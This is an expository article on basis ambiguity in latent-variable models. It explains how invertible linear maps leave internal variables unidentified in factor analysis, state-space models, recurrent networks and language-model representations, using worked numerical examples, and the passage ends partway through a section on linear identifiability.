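# Basis Ambiguity in Latent Representations: Why Invertible Linear Maps Leave Internal Variables Unidentified

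## Latent variables, coordinates and changes of basis

Basis ambiguity is the fact that models whose internal variables differ by an invertible linear map can behave identically. Suppose a model computes its outputs from a few internal quantities. We can replace those quantities with any reversible linear mixtures of themselves and keep every output the same by adjusting the weights applied to them. Psychologists were already facing this problem in the 1930s, when they tried to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities. It now arises in neural networks because researchers are trying to work out what each number inside a trained model stands for.

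A latent variable is an internal quantity of a model that nobody observes directly. Suppose a psychologist has the marks of a thousand students in ten subjects and explains them by two abilities, verbal (v) and mathematical (m). A student's mark in astronomy is 10v + 6m plus some error, and the mark in literature is 12v + 2m plus some error. The psychologist sees only the marks and has to infer both the abilities and the weights, such as 10 and 6, from how marks in different subjects vary together.

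A neural network computes internal quantities, called activations, on the way from input to output. The vector of activations for an input is the network's representation of that input. In a language model this vector has thousands of entries, and researchers often read it as a set of concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does so with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the technique estimates how much a small change in the activations would raise the word's score, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. This gives each word a direction, and the words whose directions best match the current activations are used to describe them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the description included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor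 the answer.

### A vector and its coordinates

The profile of a student with v = 3 and m = 1 is a point in a plane, and the pair (3, 1) describes how far that point lies along two chosen directions. A basis is a set of K independent directions, where K is the number of latent variables and "independent" means that no direction is a combination of the others. The same point is described by different numbers if we choose a different basis.

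A second psychologist might use verbal ability v and total ability t = v + m. The same student now has coordinates (3, 4). The formula for astronomy becomes 4v + 6t, the one for literature becomes 10v + 2t, and the predicted marks are still 36 and 38. Each student's verbal ability has the same value as before, but its weight in astronomy has dropped from 10 to 4 because the other variable changed from m to t. So the importance of a latent variable can depend on which other variables are used with it.

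The matrix M with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns (v, m) into (v, t). Its inverse M⁻¹, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), turns (v, t) back into (v, m), so the change loses no information. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) would return t and 2t, which do not determine v. In general, if z is the vector of latent variables and W holds the weights applied to it, the change replaces z by Mz and W by WM⁻¹, which leaves the product unchanged because WM⁻¹Mz = Wz.

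The invertible K × K real matrices form a group called the general linear group, written GL_K(R). The product of two invertible matrices is invertible, every invertible matrix has an inverse that undoes it, and the identity matrix, which changes nothing, is also in the group. These properties sort models into families, with each model in exactly one family. If one invertible change takes model A to model B and another takes B to C, then a single invertible change takes A to C, and its inverse takes C back to A.

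### Identifiability

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a probabilistic model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Identifiability depends on the model, not the estimation method, so a better algorithm or a larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

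Their example is a coin toss. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the toss by drawing a latent number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

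Still, the tosses do determine the ratio. Any two settings that fit equally well differ by a common positive factor, and the positive numbers form a group under multiplication. More generally, a model is "identifiable up to a group" G if, whenever two parameter settings produce the same distribution, some element of G carries one setting into the other. *Efficient Analysis of Latent Spaces in Heterogeneous Networks* (2024) gives this definition for the group of orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths and angles. The definition limits how equally good settings can differ, so a smaller group means that the data determine more about the parameters.

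### The ladder of groups

Four groups come up again and again in work on latent variables.

| Identifiable up to | Matrices in the group | What an interpreter may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| GL_K(R) | All invertible matrices | The K variables jointly carry certain information, and a linear formula can extract it, but no single coordinate, length or angle means anything. |
| Orthogonal maps | Rotations, possibly with a reflection | Distances between representations and angles between directions are meaningful as well, though the axes are still arbitrary. |
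| Signed permutations with rescaling | Exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column | Each coordinate is a variable in its own right, with an arbitrary unit, sign and place in the list. |
| Permutations | A single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | Each variable has a definite value, and only the numbering is arbitrary. |

The rungs are ordered by size, but the third is not contained in the second, because rescaling maps can change lengths and so need not be orthogonal. Moving from the second rung to the third therefore fixes the axes but leaves lengths undetermined. Once a convention fixes the units, for instance by giving every latent variable a variance of one, only signed permutations remain, and these are orthogonal. For K = 1,000, a matrix in GL_K(R) has a million free parameters, an orthogonal matrix has 499,500, a rescaled permutation has 1,000, and a plain permutation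 has no continuous parameters.

*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes the ambiguity of linear latent-variable models as affine, meaning an invertible matrix plus a shift of the origin. Statisticians usually remove part of this ambiguity by convention, requiring the latent variables to have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. If z meets these conditions, the covariance matrix of Mz is MMᵀ, where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Mz then meets the conditions only if MMᵀ is the identity, which means that M is orthogonal.

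Factor analysis, the classical method for the test-score problem, determines the latent variables only up to a rotation. It assumes they are Gaussian, and rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variances. If v and m satisfy the conventions, so do (v + m)/√2 and (v − m)/√2, and the marks give no basis for choosing "verbal and mathematical" over "general level and tilt towards words". As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, if the latent variables are instead independent and non-Gaussian, only their order and signs remain undetermined.

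Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, cover both cases with one theorem. A change of latent variables is undetectable exactly when it meets two conditions. Some allowed function must produce the same data from the changed variables as another allowed function produces from the originals, and the change must turn one allowed distribution of the latent variables into another. Factor analysis allows only one distribution, which rotations preserve but rescalings alter. Independent component analysis, the non-Gaussian method, does not fix the distributions, so it cannot rule out rescalings.

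Not every use of latent variables requires identifying them fully. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's criterion is that a use is safe if its result is the same for every member of the family. Predicting a student's mark meets this criterion however large the family is. Counting how many abilities a subject depends on fails it when the family includes every invertible linear map. For example, a subject whose mark is 6m depends on one variable in the first psychologist's account and on two in the second's, where the same mark is 6t − 6v. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, proved that for almost every invertible matrix, a linear function that depends on only some coordinates depends on all of them after the change of basis. The change preserves a function's smoothness and the dimension of the surface on which the representations lie.

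### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The layer's attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others, then adds a mixture of their information weighted accordingly. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (for example, replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after any layer as the token's initial embedding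 plus the sum of everything that attention and MLP blocks have added so far, ignoring normalisation steps. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

### Neurons, features and readouts

A neuron is one coordinate axis of an activation vector, and its activation is the vector's entry on that axis. In interpretability research, a feature most commonly means a direction that corresponds to a concept, and this direction need not lie along any neuron's axis. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Early researchers had often hoped that neurons and features would coincide, with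 one neuron for blue and another for dogs.

Whether it makes sense to interpret a neuron depends on which part of the network it is in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that applying an invertible matrix to a model's word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow produces a model that behaves identically but has different axes. In the hidden layer of an MLP, this fails for most matrices because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so mixing the entries beforehand changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis, and typically reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. They add that features are not guaranteed to align with a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation to distinguish its axes from other directions, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged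 Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that its axes are distinct in practice.

The word "direction" can mean two things. A readout, or probe, is a vector w whose inner product with a representation gives the value of some variable. A feature direction is the direction in which the representation moves when that variable increases and the others stay fixed. In the second psychologist's coordinates (v, t), the readout for verbal ability is (1, 0), since v is the first entry. But if a student's verbal ability rises by one while mathematical ability stays fixed, the total also rises by one, so the feature direction is (1, 1). For mathematical ability, the readout is (−1, 1) and the feature direction is (0, 1).

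Feature directions and readouts also transform differently under a change of basis. When z becomes Mz, a feature direction f becomes Mf, whereas a readout w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. The inner product of w and f stays the same, so a step along the feature direction still changes the readout's value by the same amount. The two rules agree for every vector only when M is orthogonal, which is one reason people who think in terms of rotations easily overlook the difference.

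In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed a range of directions for concepts such as truthfulness in three language models. For truthfulness, the directions ranged from one built to separate true from false answers as cleanly as possible to the difference between the average representations of the two classes. The study used every direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, but this does not necessarily help steer the model towards a concept. The directions came from closed formulas,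 so the result may not extend to probes trained by other means.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly distinguishes a decoding probe, which predicts a property from the representation, from an encoding probe, which predicts the representation from the property. Neuroscientists have long used both kinds of probe.

### Which variables are the model's own?

The psychologist never observes v and m, whereas anyone with access to a neural network can read its activations exactly. Those activations are facts about that network, but it is still unclear whether they are the variables worth naming, because another network could store mixtures of them and produce the same output for every input.

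When two sets of internal variables explain the same behaviour equally well, it is unclear which one is the model's own. Interpretability research faces this problem well beyond changes of basis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several incompatible explanations for the behaviour of small trained networks, all of which met the same strict causal criteria. Some posited different algorithms, and others placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces a range of failures in the field to this kind of non-identifiability, including explanations that fit the same observations but diverge on new data.

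Basis ambiguity is a more tractable case because we can write down the rival explanations as a family, with one for each matrix in the group. We cannot tell them apart from the model's behaviour alone. Any reason to treat one as the model's own must come from something else, such as the architecture, the training process, a measurement made outside the model, or an assumption about the model's variables.

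## Why neither outputs nor dynamics fix the basis

The psychologists' change of basis works for any model that computes its outputs as x = Lz, where z holds the latent variables and L the weights. For any invertible matrix S, we can insert S⁻¹S, which is the identity matrix:

x = Lz = L(S⁻¹S)z = (LS⁻¹)(Sz).

The last expression is a model of the same form, with latent variables Sz and weights LS⁻¹. The two models give the same output for every value of z, including values that never appeared in the data, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart.

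### Static models

Suppose a model has three outputs and two latent variables, and L has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two outputs equal the first and second latent variables, and the third output is their sum. With z = (2, 1), the outputs are (2, 1, 3).

Now let S have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This matrix replaces the first latent variable with the sum of the two and keeps the second, so z becomes Sz = (3, 1). The inverse S⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and LS⁻¹ has rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The outputs are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 and 3, the same as before.

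The third output now depends on one latent variable instead of both, and the first depends on both instead of one. Each weight matrix contains two zeros, so even preferring the description with more zeros would result in a tie.

The matrix S has K² free parameters. In the example, L has six weights, and a change of basis can alter them in four independent ways. The two remaining numbers specify a plane on which the third output is the sum of the first two in both descriptions. In general, a model with p outputs has pK weights, and the outputs determine only K(p − K) of them. Measuring more outputs raises that number, but K² parameters remain free.

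Applying a fixed nonlinear function after the weights does not fix the basis, because both descriptions give it the same inputs. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* studies yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student gets a test item right, where the probability of a "yes" is a rising function of a weighted sum of latent variables. Invertible linear maps cannot be detected from these outcomes either. The paper also proves that there is a second ambiguity if we assume nothing about the distribution of the latent variables. For almost all weights, a suitable change in that distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the weights. Under some regularity conditions, this second ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of questions as that number grows. The linear ambiguity does not shrink, so the paper handles it separately,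 by standardising the latent variables and comparing models with a distance that ignores rotations.

### Rotations survive the usual conventions

If we require the latent variables to be standardised (mean zero, variance one, no correlation), the only maps still allowed are the orthogonal ones, those with SSᵀ = I. In the example, the new variables have covariance matrix SSᵀ, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). This S is ruled out because the first new variable has variance 2 and correlates with the second. The requirement loses no generality, since we can standardise any set of latent variables with an invertible matrix (provided none is a linear combination of the others) and adjust the weights to match.

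Because SSᵀ is symmetric, the condition SSᵀ = I places K(K + 1)/2 separate equations on the K² entries of S, leaving K(K − 1)/2 free parameters. With two latent variables, the only free parameter is the angle of rotation.

Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives new variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, and the rows of L become roughly (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). The rotation changes every weight but preserves the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, so LLᵀ, the matrix of their inner products, stays the same.

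If the latent variables are Gaussian, the data do not determine the angle. The density at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, ‖z‖, which a rotation preserves. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a rougher counting argument. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to solve for the n² weights of a square mixing matrix.

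Adding measurement noise to the outputs does not fix the basis. If the noise has covariance matrix Ψ, the outputs have covariance LLᵀ + Ψ. Replacing L by LQᵀ for an orthogonal Q gives LQᵀQLᵀ + Ψ, which is the same matrix. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of LLᵀ but does not help distinguish L from LQᵀ. This is the rotation indeterminacy of factor analysis, and resolving it requires either a rule for preferring some rotations or non-Gaussian latent variables.

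Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated is itself a choice. Verbal and mathematical ability may well be correlated, and a psychologist who wants to allow for this can require only unit variances, which leaves K² − K free parameters, twice as many as before. The textbook description of factor analysis as "identifiable up to rotation" therefore depends partly on a convention that does not come from the data.

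Two-layer linear neural networks have a similar ambiguity. Such a network computes hidden activity h = W₁x from its input x and then an output W₂h, so replacing W₁ with SW₁ and W₂ with W₂S⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible S. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all the weights that minimize training error in these networks. Its smallest case has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, and is trained on a single example. The weight into the hidden neuron and the weight out of it can both vary, but if one grows, the other has to shrink. This is the symmetry for K = 1, where S is a non-zero number.

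In larger networks, many of the equally good solutions have almost arbitrary hidden representations. Braun and colleagues also examined the solutions with the smallest weights and those with the smallest hidden activity. Under each constraint, the activity of individual neurons still looks unstructured, but all solutions have the same similarities between the representations of different inputs. This fits the pattern above, since a constraint on size rules out stretching but allows rotation. In one task, the inputs stood for items in a family tree of categories. The solutions with the smallest activity reproduced the tree in their similarities, while those with the smallest weights did so only weakly. An ordinary least-squares solution showed clear structure that did not match the tree, so structure in a hidden layer is weak evidence about the task the network performs.

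### Models that evolve in time

Observing a system's outputs over time, like observing them at a single moment, does not fix the basis of its internal variables. This holds even when two variables decay at different rates, which seems to make them easy to tell apart.

The standard linear model of this kind is the state-space model, which engineers use for control and economists for forecasting:

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) and x(t) = Cz(t).

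Here u is an input from outside, A describes how the latent variables influence their own next values, B how the input drives them, and C how they produce the outputs. Multiplying the first equation by S and inserting S⁻¹S gives

Sz(t + 1) = (SAS⁻¹)Sz(t) + (SB)u(t) and x(t) = (CS⁻¹)Sz(t).

So (A, B, C) becomes (SAS⁻¹, SB, CS⁻¹). Mathematicians call the change from A to SAS⁻¹ a similarity transformation.

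When a model at rest receives a single pulse of input, its output is CB one step later, then CAB, then CA²B, and so on. In the new description, the third output is (CS⁻¹)(SAS⁻¹)(SAS⁻¹)(SB). Each S⁻¹ cancels with the S next to it, leaving CA²B. The same happens at every step, and because the model is linear, its responses to pulses determine its response to any other input.

The change of basis also preserves the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv, so the dynamics only scale v. Then (SAS⁻¹)(Sv) = SAv = λSv, so SAS⁻¹ has the same eigenvalue λ, with eigenvector Sv instead of v.

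Take A to be diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and keep S and z from the static example, with C equal to the old L. Without any input, one step of time looks like this:

| | Original variables | After the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state now | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Rows of the dynamics matrix | (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5) |
| Latent state one step later | (1.8, 0.5) | (2.3, 0.5) |
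| Rows of the output matrix | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Outputs one step later | (1.8, 0.5, 2.3) | (1.8, 0.5, 2.3) |
| Eigenvalues | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 |

The two original variables do not affect each other. One loses a tenth of its value at each step and the other loses half. After the change of basis, each unit of the second variable subtracts 0.4 from the first at each step. A diagram of which variable influences which would have an arrow in the new basis but none in the original, although the system and its outputs are the same.

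For linear systems, this is also the only ambiguity. If the inputs can drive the original model's latent state anywhere, and any difference between two latent states eventually shows up in the outputs, then a standard result in control theory applies: any other linear model with K latent variables and the same responses is related to the original by exactly one invertible matrix S.

The inputs are often unobserved, and the model treats them as random disturbances. If these are Gaussian with covariance matrix V, they remain Gaussian after the change of basis, with covariance SVSᵀ. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) accordingly describes Gaussian state-space models as identified only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map. Requiring V to be the identity still leaves the basis undetermined up to a rotation,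 as in factor analysis.

### Do eigenvectors supply a natural basis?

One could object that the left-hand column of the table is the better description, and that it can be found mechanically by using the eigenvectors of the dynamics matrix as the basis. In the right-hand column, these eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and expressing the state in terms of them recovers the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5. Two researchers who started from different mixtures would then end up with the same pair of variables.

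Even so, they would not agree on units. If A is diagonal, then DAD⁻¹ = A for any invertible diagonal matrix D, so we can multiply each variable by any non-zero number and adjust B and C to compensate. The method also requires distinct eigenvalues. If both variables faded at a rate of 0.9, A would be 0.9 times the identity and SAS⁻¹ would equal A for every invertible S, so the dynamics would not determine the axes at all. Some matrices have complex eigenvalues, which correspond to oscillations and determine a plane instead of two separate directions. Others, such as the one with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), have too few eigenvectors to form a basis.

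The bigger problem is that researchers can agree on variables that are not the system's own. Suppose the right-hand column describes a patient. The first variable is inflammation, which falls by 10% an hour without treatment. The second is the amount of a drug in the blood. The body clears half of the drug every hour, and each unit of it removes 0.4 units of inflammation in that time. The eigenvector method replaces "inflammation" with "inflammation minus drug", because that quantity fades at a steady 10% an hour whatever the dose. This makes calculation easier, but a doctor probably would not call it the real variable. Eigenvectors recover the true variables only if we assume that those variables do not influence each other, and we cannot test that assumption from the outputs.

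Many physical variables do not evolve independently. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its angular velocity. The velocity changes the angle, and gravity changes the velocity by an amount that depends on the angle. For small swings without friction, the eigenvalues are complex and no real eigenvectors exist. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on videos of a real pendulum to find a compressed description of the recent past that best predicts an equally compressed description of the near future. The network was not given angles or velocities. With two latent variables, it recovered the known space of pendulum states, drawn with the angle running around a circle and the velocity as the distance from its centre, but only up to a rotation and a reflection. This is probably because the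 training penalises departures from a standard Gaussian, which has a definite scale but no preferred direction.

Chang and Kim study a model in which each latent variable has separate dynamics and the outputs can depend on the latent variables nonlinearly. They prove that the variables are identifiable up to their order and a scale and shift for each. Besides separate dynamics, the proof requires non-Gaussian random disturbances whose distribution varies with a context that the researcher observes, such as the time of year. With the type of disturbance they used, r latent variables need at least r + 1 sufficiently different contexts. They add that the argument fails for Gaussian disturbances and for variables that influence each other.

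In simulations with limited data (five latent variables, 20 outputs and 200 time steps), the variables recovered by the identifiable model had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true ones. A classical dynamic factor model reached 0.47, and a standard variational autoencoder, a neural network with no identifiability guarantee, reached 0.61. When the simulated data had no dynamics, the autoencoder did better than the identifiable model, at 0.64 against 0.57. So a proof of identifiability does not mean that an algorithm will find the variables in a sample of realistic size.

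### Latent processing units

The examples so far have mostly been linear, but brains and most artificial networks are nonlinear. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to a broad class of nonlinear recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another over time. It starts from representational drift, seen in long recordings from animals, where the stimuli that a neuron responds to can change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. If single neurons are this unreliable, the stable computation may lie in a few latent variables spread across the population.

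Let r be the activity of n neurons and z a much shorter vector of K latent variables (the paper writes κ for z). Two maps connect them. The encoding is linear, z = Nr, so each latent variable is a weighted sum of neural activity. The embedding is nonlinear and describes how the latent variables drive the neurons:

τ dr/dt = −r + f(Mz + input).

Here τ is the neurons' time constant, M holds the embedding weights, and f is a squashing function such as tanh, applied to each neuron separately. Each neuron's activity moves towards a level determined by the latent variables and the input.

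Putting z = Nr into this equation gives an ordinary recurrent network whose connection matrix is W = MN. Such a matrix has rank K at most, which means that its n² connections come from only 2nK numbers. For 1,000 neurons and two latent variables, that is a million connections from 4,000 numbers. Multiplying the equation by N instead gives

τ dz/dt = −z + Nf(Mz + input).

The neural activity r has dropped out, so the latent variables evolve by a law of their own.

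Dinc and colleagues call such a set of variables a latent processing unit if it meets two requirements. First, the variables must be computable from the neural activity and follow a self-contained law, as they do here. Second, a network with enough neurons must be able to approximate any K-dimensional dynamical system through changes to its weights. The second requirement holds because Nf(Mz + input) is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and such networks can approximate any continuous function. Most computations need the nonlinearity, because with a linear encoding and a linear embedding the latent variables could only decay, oscillate or grow without limit.

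Two sets of latent variables count as equivalent here if they meet two conditions. Dynamical invariance requires that the new variables also form a latent processing unit and that the neurons behave exactly as before. Output invariance requires that any behaviour computed from the neural activity stays the same. Every invertible linear map S satisfies both. When z becomes Sz, N becomes SN and M becomes MS⁻¹, so the connection matrix is still MS⁻¹SN = MN. A decoder D becomes DS⁻¹ and gives the same output, since DS⁻¹Sz = Dz.

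Unlike in the earlier examples, changing the basis here leaves every weight in the network unchanged. Someone who measured every neuron and connection perfectly would know W, but W can be factorised into an M and an N in infinitely many ways, each with its own latent variables. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, likewise note that a low-rank connection matrix makes it hard to assign distinct roles to the latent dimensions. They address this by assuming that groups of latent variables are independent.

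### Why the ambiguity is linear

The ambiguity is much larger if the encoding may be nonlinear, because any smooth function of the latent variables with a smooth inverse then gives another valid set. For example, we could replace (z₁, z₂) by (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). Subtracting z₁² from the second variable undoes the change, and the new pair follows a self-contained law because the old pair does. Such maps can bend straight lines, so whether a path in latent space is straight depends on the choice of variables.

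A linear encoding rules out this nonlinear change of variables. The new second variable contains z₁², which is the square of a weighted sum of neural activity and therefore not a weighted sum. More generally, if N has rank K, then Nr takes every value in K-dimensional space as r varies, so T(Nr) is linear in r only if T is linear. The remaining changes of variables are the invertible linear maps, GL_K(R).

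The usefulness of this argument depends on whether real networks encode their variables linearly. Dinc and colleagues acknowledge that latent processing units are linearly identifiable "by definition". The argument also treats r as free to take any value, but a recording covers only the activity patterns that occurred. On a limited set of patterns, a nonlinear function of z can equal a weighted sum of neurons, so the recording can be consistent with more sets of latent variables than the theory allows.

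A reanalysis of recordings from 21,570 neurons in six mice provides some evidence that linear decoding is good enough in practice. The mice saw moving stripes and had to lick a spout or hold back depending on the orientation. Linear decoders identified the type of trial about as well as nonlinear ones in all the cortical regions tested. After the activity was compressed to three dimensions, the linear decoders were slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. But the decoders had to recover only one yes-or-no variable, which is about the easiest case for a linear method.

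### What a change of basis cannot do to a neuron

Each neuron's row of embedding weights in M determines how its activity depends on the latent variables. If four neurons have rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the same S as before changes these to (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0).

Neuroscientists call a neuron mixed-selective if it responds to several variables at once. In the first description, the third neuron is mixed-selective and the first is not. In the second description, the reverse is true. So the label only has meaning relative to a choice of variables. The fourth neuron's weights, however, are zero in every basis, because multiplying a row of zeros by any matrix gives zeros. Dinc and colleagues conclude that no change of basis can turn a neuron that doesn't encode the latent variables into one that does.

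The same reasoning applies to the encoding weights, which determine how much each neuron contributes to the latent variables. If a neuron's column in N is zero, its column in SN is also zero. Such a neuron can still have non-zero embedding weights, in which case it responds to the latent variables without influencing them. The paper calls these neurons redundant. An experimenter looking only at responses could not tell them apart from neurons that contribute to the latent variables.

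To show this, Dinc and colleagues took a 100-neuron network that had learned to remember two binary inputs, then added 100 redundant neurons and random connections among all 200. The random connections were roughly twice as strong as the structured ones. Pushing the original neurons changed what the network remembered, but pushing the redundant ones did not, and the network soon returned to its earlier activity even though the redundant neurons had connections to the original ones. A map of the wiring would not have revealed which neurons could change the memory either.

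### Reading out without a basis

A muscle or another brain region can use latent variables that have no definite axes. Suppose the behaviour is a linear function of the latent variables, y = Dz + d. Since z = Nr, y = (DN)r + d, which is a weighted sum of neural activity plus a constant. Changing the basis turns DN into DS⁻¹SN, which equals DN. A downstream neuron therefore needs only the weights in DN, not D, N or z separately. Researchers can align the latent variables with a network's outputs to make them easier to interpret, as Dinc and colleagues did for their memory networks, but the network does not need this alignment.

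But a weighted sum of neural activity is a function of the latent variables only if its weights lie in the encoding subspace, the space that the rows of N span. Otherwise, two activity patterns with the same z can produce different outputs. This subspace does not depend on the basis, because every S cancels when we replace N with SN in its projection matrix, Nᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹N.

When the behaviour is a nonlinear function of the latent variables, such as their product, the paper makes that product an additional latent variable. Its rate of change depends only on the existing variables and the input, so the enlarged set still follows a self-contained law, and a linear readout can now recover the product. In general, K latent variables and B outputs require at most K + B dimensions. This proves that a network with linear readouts can exist, given enough neurons, but not that any particular network works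 this way. The neurons may also need new connections to support the extra variables.

A disturbance perpendicular to the encoding subspace leaves z unchanged and decays exponentially with time constant τ. The same geometry offers an explanation for drift. If the embedding weights change slightly, each neuron's activity changes slightly, and the latent variables change by the sum of these changes weighted by N. In a large network, this sum is approximately zero when the drift is perpendicular to the encoding subspace and unrelated to how close each neuron is to saturation.

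Simulations of the memory network support this. The network has four stable states, one for each combination of two bits. Strong drift perpendicular to the encoding subspace changed the responses of many neurons but preserved all four states. This drift had a standard deviation of 0.8, while the largest weights were around 1. A drift of only 0.1 within the subspace destroyed all four states. Larger networks tolerated random drift better, but even 300,000 neurons did not protect against drift within the subspace.

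Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, does not reliably find this subspace. For example, a single latent variable between 0 and 1 might drive three neurons that stay silent until it passes 0, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, and whose activity then rises as much as the variable does. As the variable takes the values 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the activity patterns are (1/3, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1, 2/3, 1/3). No plane through the origin contains all three. With n neurons and evenly spaced thresholds, activity driven by one latent variable can span n dimensions. In a simulation with ten-dimensional latent variables, Dinc and colleagues found about half the variance of neural activity in components that had little or no correlation with those variables.

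They also advise experimenters to think of an intervention as acting on the whole encoding subspace rather than on one latent variable. A feature's direction depends on which other variables are held fixed. In the earlier examples, raising only the second variable moves z by (0, 1) in the original basis and by (−1, 1) in the other.

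## What training on predictions determines about a network's representation

The ambiguity of latent processing units is linear because their definition requires a linear encoding. Deep networks have no such requirement and compute their representations through many nonlinear layers, so two networks trained on the same data could in principle represent their inputs in unrelated ways. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two networks from a large family make identical predictions and meet a few conditions, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This family includes many classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

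### The theorem and its proof

All networks in this family end with the same step. The network turns an input x, such as an image or the text so far, into a representation f(x) with K entries. Every possible answer y, such as a class label or a next token, has its own vector g(y), called its unembedding. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the answer's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

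p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The function f can be as nonlinear as we like.

The sum is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we divide the probability of one answer by that of another. If y₀ is a fixed reference answer, taking logarithms gives

log[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now suppose a second network, with functions f′ and g′, gives every answer the same probability as the first. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so

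f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each answer supplies one such equation. Choose K answers besides y₀ and write their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a K × K matrix D, and those of the second network as the rows of D′. The K equations become Df(x) = D′f′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f(x) = D⁻¹D′f′(x) = Af′(x).

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same A applies to every input. Differences between unembeddings transform by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, as readouts do.

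For example, let K = 2 and suppose the only possible next words are "milk", "tea" and "coffee". After the text "She drank a cup of", both networks give milk a probability of 1/6, tea 1/3 and coffee 1/2. The first network's unembeddings for milk, tea and coffee are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Tea is twice as likely as milk and coffee is three times as likely as milk, so f(x) must be (log 2, log 3), or about (0.69, 1.10). The second network's unembeddings for the same words are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The two entries of f′(x) must therefore add up to about 0.69, and the second must be about 1.10, so f′(x) is about (−0.41, 1.10). Here A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and it converts the second network's representation into the first's for every other text too.

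### What the proof needs

The theorem requires the last step from representation to scores to be linear. A nonlinear layer in between could undo a nonlinear distortion of the representation, leaving the outputs unchanged, so the theorem does not cover earlier layers. It still applies if a separate constant is added to each answer's score, because we can treat the constant as one more entry of g(y) and add an entry of 1 to f(x).

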